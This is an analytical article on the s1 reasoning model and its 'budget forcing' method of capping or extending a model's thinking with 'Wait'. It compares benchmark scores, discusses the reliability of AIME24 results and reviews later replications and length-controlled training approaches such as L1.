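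Shortening the model's thinking has a more predictable effect than extending it. A low cap lowers accuracy and a higher one restores it, which accounts for much of the range in the team's graphs of accuracy against thinking tokens. The graphs are good evidence that cutting the model's reasoning short hurts accuracy, but only the few runs with "Wait" provide evidence that the model gains from reasoning past its natural stopping point.

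### How s1-32B compared with other models

The main comparison, from early 2025, used these scores in per cent. The figures for o1-preview and o1 are the ones OpenAI published.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
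| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from fine-tuning, and budget forcing added only two correct answers on AIME24. s1-32B already beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests without budget forcing. With it, s1-32B came within one AIME24 problem of its teacher model, Gemini, which scored 60.0%.

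According to the abstract, s1-32B exceeds o1-preview on competition mathematics "by up to 27%". This is a relative gain. On AIME24, s1-32B scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a difference of 12.1 percentage points, or 27% of o1-preview's score. On MATH500, the relative gain is about 9%.

The lead on AIME24 is also uncertain. The test is so short that the margin of error on s1-32B's score is about 18 points either way. OpenAI's 44.6% equals 13.4 problems, so it must be an average over repeated attempts, whereas s1-32B's score comes from one run in which the model always chose its most probable next token. The 7.5-point lead on MATH500 is much more certain because that test has 500 problems.

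On GPQA Diamond, s1-32B scored 13.7 points below o1-preview. That is about 27 of the 198 questions, too many to attribute to chance. This is not surprising, because the questions require a lot of scientific knowledge and s1's training was mostly about how to reason. s1-32B matched or beat o1-preview only in mathematics, and o1 and R1 both outscored it on all three tests.

The row for s1-32B with budget forcing also combines two settings, with four extensions for AIME24 and two for MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. With two extensions, the AIME24 score would be 53.3%. The team chose the number of extensions after seeing the test results, which tends to make a method look better than it is, although here the difference is only one AIME24 problem.

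The leading models now score far higher than all these results. In Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) ranking, last updated on 16 April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 98.13% over eight runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams. s1-32B's best scores on the same two exams add up to 28 of 60 problems, or 46.7%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores are nearly perfect.

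### Is longer thinking better than more attempts?

Budget forcing is a sequential method, in which each part of the reasoning builds on what came before. A parallel method has the model attempt a question several times separately, then combines the attempts. The simplest is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Muennighoff and colleagues argued that sequential methods should be more effective because later work can use and correct earlier results, and they write on their project page that budget forcing "scales better than majority voting".

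The experiment behind this claim doesn't compare longer thinking with majority voting fairly, because the two methods ran on different models. The team used budget forcing on s1-32B but majority voting on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model before fine-tuning. Even with up to 64 attempts per question, voting never matched the accuracy of s1-32B with budget forcing. This shows that 64 votes could not make up for the missing fine-tuning. To find out whether longer thinking is better than voting, the team would have had to run both on s1-32B with the same total number of tokens.

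Zitong Yang, one of s1's authors, repeated the claim a year later in a thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), based on the same graph. The thesis also compares it to a later finding about automated research, where a search that built on earlier results in each round did better than the same number of independent ideas. The later finding doesn't fix the original comparison, though it may well be true of research ideas.

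In another s1 experiment, however, a method called REBASE improved more with additional computation on AIME24 than either longer thinking or ordinary majority voting did. REBASE is a form of tree search in which a second model scores partial solutions and the search gives more attempts to the promising ones. The team ran 16 attempts per question and took a majority vote over the results.

This time the comparison was unfair to longer thinking in some respects. The team controlled its length with step instructions, which had worked poorly in the earlier tests, and according to their notes on the code, they used older versions of the model, its training data and the evaluation. When the prompt allowed 512 steps, the model overran its context window on 12 of the 30 problems, and accuracy fell sharply. The graph also leaves out the computation used by the scoring model, so REBASE appears to need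 less computation than it did.

Neither experiment shows which approach uses a given amount of computation better. Parallel methods do have one definite advantage, since each attempt gets its own context window. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this and propose combining budget forcing with parallel methods once a single line of reasoning has filled its context window.

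## Did budget forcing hold up when others tested it?

Budget forcing only partly held up. Other researchers have found the cap on thinking useful, but adding "Wait" has raised accuracy for some models, lowered it for others and usually left the answer unchanged. Many of their tests used AIME24, where factors unrelated to reasoning ability can move a model's score by several points.

### How reliable are AIME24 scores?

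Muennighoff and colleagues report in an appendix that their scores changed significantly between runs, even though they had the model always choose its most probable next token, which should give the same output every time. The causes included tiny numerical differences that depended on how many questions the software processed at once, how it divided the model among GPUs, and whether it stopped a text and then continued it. Two outputs could match for thousands of tokens, then differ in one token and end with different answers. Extending an output always involves stopping and continuing it, so the model could answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, even with the same number of "Wait"s.

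AIME24 scores published for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, vary widely. The s1 paper lists 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, measured 77.8%, averaged over three runs. The highest and lowest scores differ by almost six problems, whereas adding "Wait" four times helped s1-32B solve only two more. Using a different prompt and more random token sampling, Wu measured 13.3% for s1's base model, half the 26.7% in the s1 paper.

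*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) studied this variation by running nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. It puts the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points, although most AIME24 figures in its final table are between 3 and 7. Moving a model to another computing cluster changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. The paper recommends at least ten runs on a test this short. By that standard, the s1 team's results cannot establish a gain of one or two problems.

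The same researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 ten times. It averaged 19.0% on AIME 2024 and 21.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the Qwen model it started from. These results support s1's fine-tuning recipe at a smaller scale, but the runs did not test budget forcing.

### Testing the cap and "Wait" separately

Wu, an independent researcher, tested the two halves of budget forcing separately on AIME24, using s1-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepSeek-V3, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. All but the two Qwen2.5-Instruct models had been fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. For s1-32B, Wu analysed outputs that the s1 team had published instead of rerunning the model independently.

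Wu could not get R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to stop reasoning on demand and left it out of the test that capped output tokens. In the other four models, accuracy fell as the cap was lowered, so plotting accuracy against length gives a rising curve. A model therefore doesn't need training on reasoning traces to show such a curve. The Qwen models started losing correct answers when the cap was about 100 tokens below the length they needed. s1-32B still gave some correct answers with a third of its original output, probably because models that reason at length often reach the answer early and then go over it again.

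With "Wait", s1-32B's score rose at the fourth use, fell at the fifth and kept fluctuating up to the seventh because the model repeatedly changed its answer to a single problem. Its answers also changed earlier, when the score was steadier. It scored 53.3% with either one or two "Wait"s, but with the second, one problem went from right to wrong and another from wrong to right.

For the other four models, Wu used "Wait" twice and averaged the results over three runs. The DeepSeek-V3 average covers only two runs because the model produced nonsense in one of the three. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of second responses that matched the first response word for word.

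| Model | Initial score | Score after two "Wait"s | Same answer after first "Wait" | Same answer after second | Identical response after second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 15.6 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 55.6 |

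The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained the most, with three more correct answers in 90 attempts. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B changed its answer only once after the first "Wait" and twice after the second. Some responses opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the earlier solution.

Wu also tried two remedies that the s1 team had suggested for repetition. Choosing tokens much more randomly reduced word-for-word repetition, but it cut the initial score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to zero. Penalising repeated words did little, because the models tended to repeat whole responses.

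These small gains do not show that "Wait" fails in s1's own setting. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and Wu's intervention on the other four models differed from s1's. The s1 software deletes the delimiter before the model gives its final answer, while Wu added "Wait" after a complete response and sent the whole conversation back. A model may be more likely to repeat an answer it has already given, so the repetition rates could be lower if "Wait" extended the reasoning before the final answer.

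### Why a capped curve is not the same as o1's gains

Wu concludes that s1's rising curve comes mainly from the cap, and contrasts it with the gains of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained purely by reinforcement learning. As training progressed, R1-Zero learned to write longer reasoning and solved more problems. It could use as many tokens as its maximum length allowed, so the longer reasoning came with new abilities.

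s1's curve comes from a single finished model, and mostly from interrupting it. Collecting exam papers early would give a similar curve for almost any student, without showing that anyone would benefit from more time than they normally take.

The comparison with R1-Zero is not quite like for like, because it matches a model's improvement during training against one model's results at different thinking lengths. OpenAI had reported that o1 improved with both more training and longer thinking, and the s1 team was trying to reproduce the gains from longer thinking. But Wu's point about the cap still holds, and Muennighoff and colleagues had partly conceded it, writing that their wide range of accuracies was due in part to the predictable effect of scaling thinking down.

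### "Wait" on other reasoning models

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a closer copy of s1's method for extending thinking. They used three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. As thinking lengthened, accuracy on three mathematics tests rose and then fell. The smallest model scored 82.2% on grade-school problems using an average of 385 thinking tokens, 87.3% using 1,100, and 70.3% using nearly 16,000. On MATH500, its score rose from 83.2% to 84.7% before dropping to 78.3%.

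Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains are an illusion caused by more varied answers. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line and follow a bell curve with mean μₐ and variance σₐ². The reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer μᵣ with variance σᵣ². The average reward is then

1/√(2π(σᵣ² + σₐ²)) × exp(−(μᵣ − μₐ)² / (2(σᵣ² + σₐ²))).

If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, spreading its answers out puts more of them near the best one. The average reward peaks when σᵣ² + σₐ² equals (μᵣ − μₐ)², and spread beyond that point lowers it. If the typical answer is already the best one, any added spread lowers the average reward.

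The smallest model's answers did become more varied as it thought longer. On grade-school problems, the entropy of its answers, a measure of their spread, rose from 0.23 to 2.79. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because longer thinking could change accuracy and variety for separate reasons, and answers to mathematics problems do not lie along a line. "Illusion" is also too strong a word, because if a model gets more questions right, its score has really improved, even if its reasoning is no better.

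*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, by Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), includes larger models. They had five models continue each solution to 90 AIME problems 40 times, each time adding "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave the higher probability. Accuracy fell steadily for an early version of QwQ-32B and for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. It rose and then fluctuated for LIMO and DeepSeek's 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, with little benefit after about ten continuations.

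The models changed wrong answers to right ones in fewer than 10% of cases. When the first answer was wrong, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept it 72% of the time. QwQ kept its wrong answers only 32% of the time, but it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Reconsidering is therefore not enough, because the model also has to recognise which answer is better. Zeng and colleagues' results include many cases of what *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens without changing the result, and harmful overthinking, which makes a right answer wrong.

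"Wait" may cause the decline by interrupting the model unnaturally. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared forced reasoning with 312 samples in which a 32-billion-parameter R1 model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy for natural reasoning was 52.1% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% at 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy for forced reasoning was almost the same, at 52.4% and 48.2%. This suggests that "Wait" is not the only cause, but models naturally write more on harder problems, so difficulty could account for much of the natural decline. On MATH500, the best thinking budget ranged from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest, so any fixed number of "Wait"s is likely to be wrong for many questions.

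Ghosal and colleagues also compared longer thinking with majority voting on the same model and with the same number of tokens, which the s1 paper had not done. With 16,000 tokens per grade-school problem, extending thinking with "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8 points, while voting over separate attempts raised it by 10.1. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that separate attempts scaled better than repeated revision for QwQ and the R1 models. These results contradict the s1 team's claim that sequential methods should scale better, at least for the models tested. But the 16,000 tokens in Ghosal and colleagues' test were about 40 times what their model normally used on those problems, which puts longer thinking at a severe disadvantage.

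### Other languages and factual questions

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested budget forcing in 55 languages. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of R1's reasoning examples, translated by GPT-4o, and gave it budgets of roughly 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Budget forcing added 20 points on AIME in English, or six problems, but an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages. The budgets could both cut thinking short and extend it, so some of the English gain may have come from raising a limit that had cut thinking short rather than from adding "Wait".

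Longer thinking also does little for questions that depend mainly on knowing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that accuracy fluctuated as budget forcing lengthened the thinking of two models, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model and Qwen3-14B. For most of the 14 models in the study, more thinking did not reduce the rate of invented facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on one test when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. The smallest budget had often stopped them before they finished, so the initial gain again came from relaxing a cap.

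### The cap as a research tool

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues at JetBrains Research, 2026) used both halves of budget forcing to study a problem in reinforcement learning. To save money, developers usually limit how long a model's attempts can be during training and give no reward to any that run out of tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models under such limits, repeated the mathematics training with three random seeds, and tested the trained models on AIME 2024 and 2025.

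Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, scored 34.8 points higher than its untrained version when both had 4,000 tokens. When both had 64,000, it scored 30.2 points lower. The trained model still wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average, while the untrained one wrote 27,300 and kept improving. All 18 mathematics training runs showed this reversal. The researchers call it budget internalization, because the training limit becomes part of the model's behaviour.

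A comparison at 4,000 tokens is hard to interpret unless the model is made to answer at the limit. The untrained model never finished an AIME problem within 4,000 tokens, so its low score could mean that it couldn't solve the problems or that it ran out of tokens first. When the researchers ended its thinking and asked for an answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on a coding test and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing could account for perhaps 25 of those 56 points. Even so, much of the untrained model's shortfall at 4,000 tokens came from not reaching an answer before the limit.

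They then used "Wait" up to four times on the trained model to see whether it was just stopping too early. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per question. Its AIME score did not change, but it gained 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on the coding test. Zavidnyi and colleagues take this as evidence that training had compressed the model's reasoning and not just taught it to stop early. The s1 team had left open whether extensions would work better on models trained by reinforcement learning. They did not in this test, but the extended reasoning was still less than a third as long as the untrained model's, and training under a tight limit is a special case.

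The cap also works only if the model answers once its thinking ends, and Wu could not get R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to do so. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that small fine-tuned models sometimes kept correcting themselves after the prompt for a final answer, until they ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

### Training models to keep to a budget

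Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to plan its reasoning around a stated length. The best-known example is *L1* by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025). They added an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each mathematics question and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

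Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, so a correct answer that misses by that much still gets a higher reward than a wrong one of exactly the target length. After 700 training steps, average lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics tests, though errors were 20% to 40% on other subjects. The s1 team had tried a similar instruction using supervised fine-tuning alone, and their model had largely failed to follow it.

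Aggarwal and Welleck also applied s1's budget forcing to the model they had trained L1 from. L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, where budget forcing often cut the reasoning off partway. Because budget forcing did so badly at short lengths, its accuracy rose more steeply with the logarithm of length, with a slope of 0.37 compared with 0.24 for L1. The s1 team's scaling measure is flawed because it rates a steeper slope as better even when the slope results from lower accuracy at short lengths.

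L1's advantage is that it uses a small budget well, which does not show that it can solve harder problems. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten-run tests, the two versions of L1 averaged 24.4% and 27.7% on AIME24, while the model they were trained from, which could reason for longer, averaged 37.0%. Budget forcing needs no training, so it is still easier to use for a quick experiment.

Other developers have taken up the trained approach. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 400 steps of training with L1's rewards and the same five token limits, from 1,024 to 16,384, that the s1 team had tried in its prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested two simpler rewards, one that only penalised going over the budget and one that required the model to stay close to it. The second improved adherence and made the model more accurate when prompted to think for longer.

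### The s1 team's later position

The s1 team's closest thing to a reply is Zitong Yang's March 2026 thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*. Yang repeats the original paper's two limits, that accuracy levels off and that the context window is limited in size, but in that discussion he does not address the later findings that "Wait" can lower accuracy or that voting can make better use of the same tokens.

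Yang still concludes generally that "even a crude intervention" such as "Wait" improves performance, and uses this to argue for spending more computation on searching for research ideas. The conclusion fits s1-32B's AIME scores but is too broad for reasoning models in general, because the s1 team's own s1.1 model had already gained nothing from "Wait" on either AIME.
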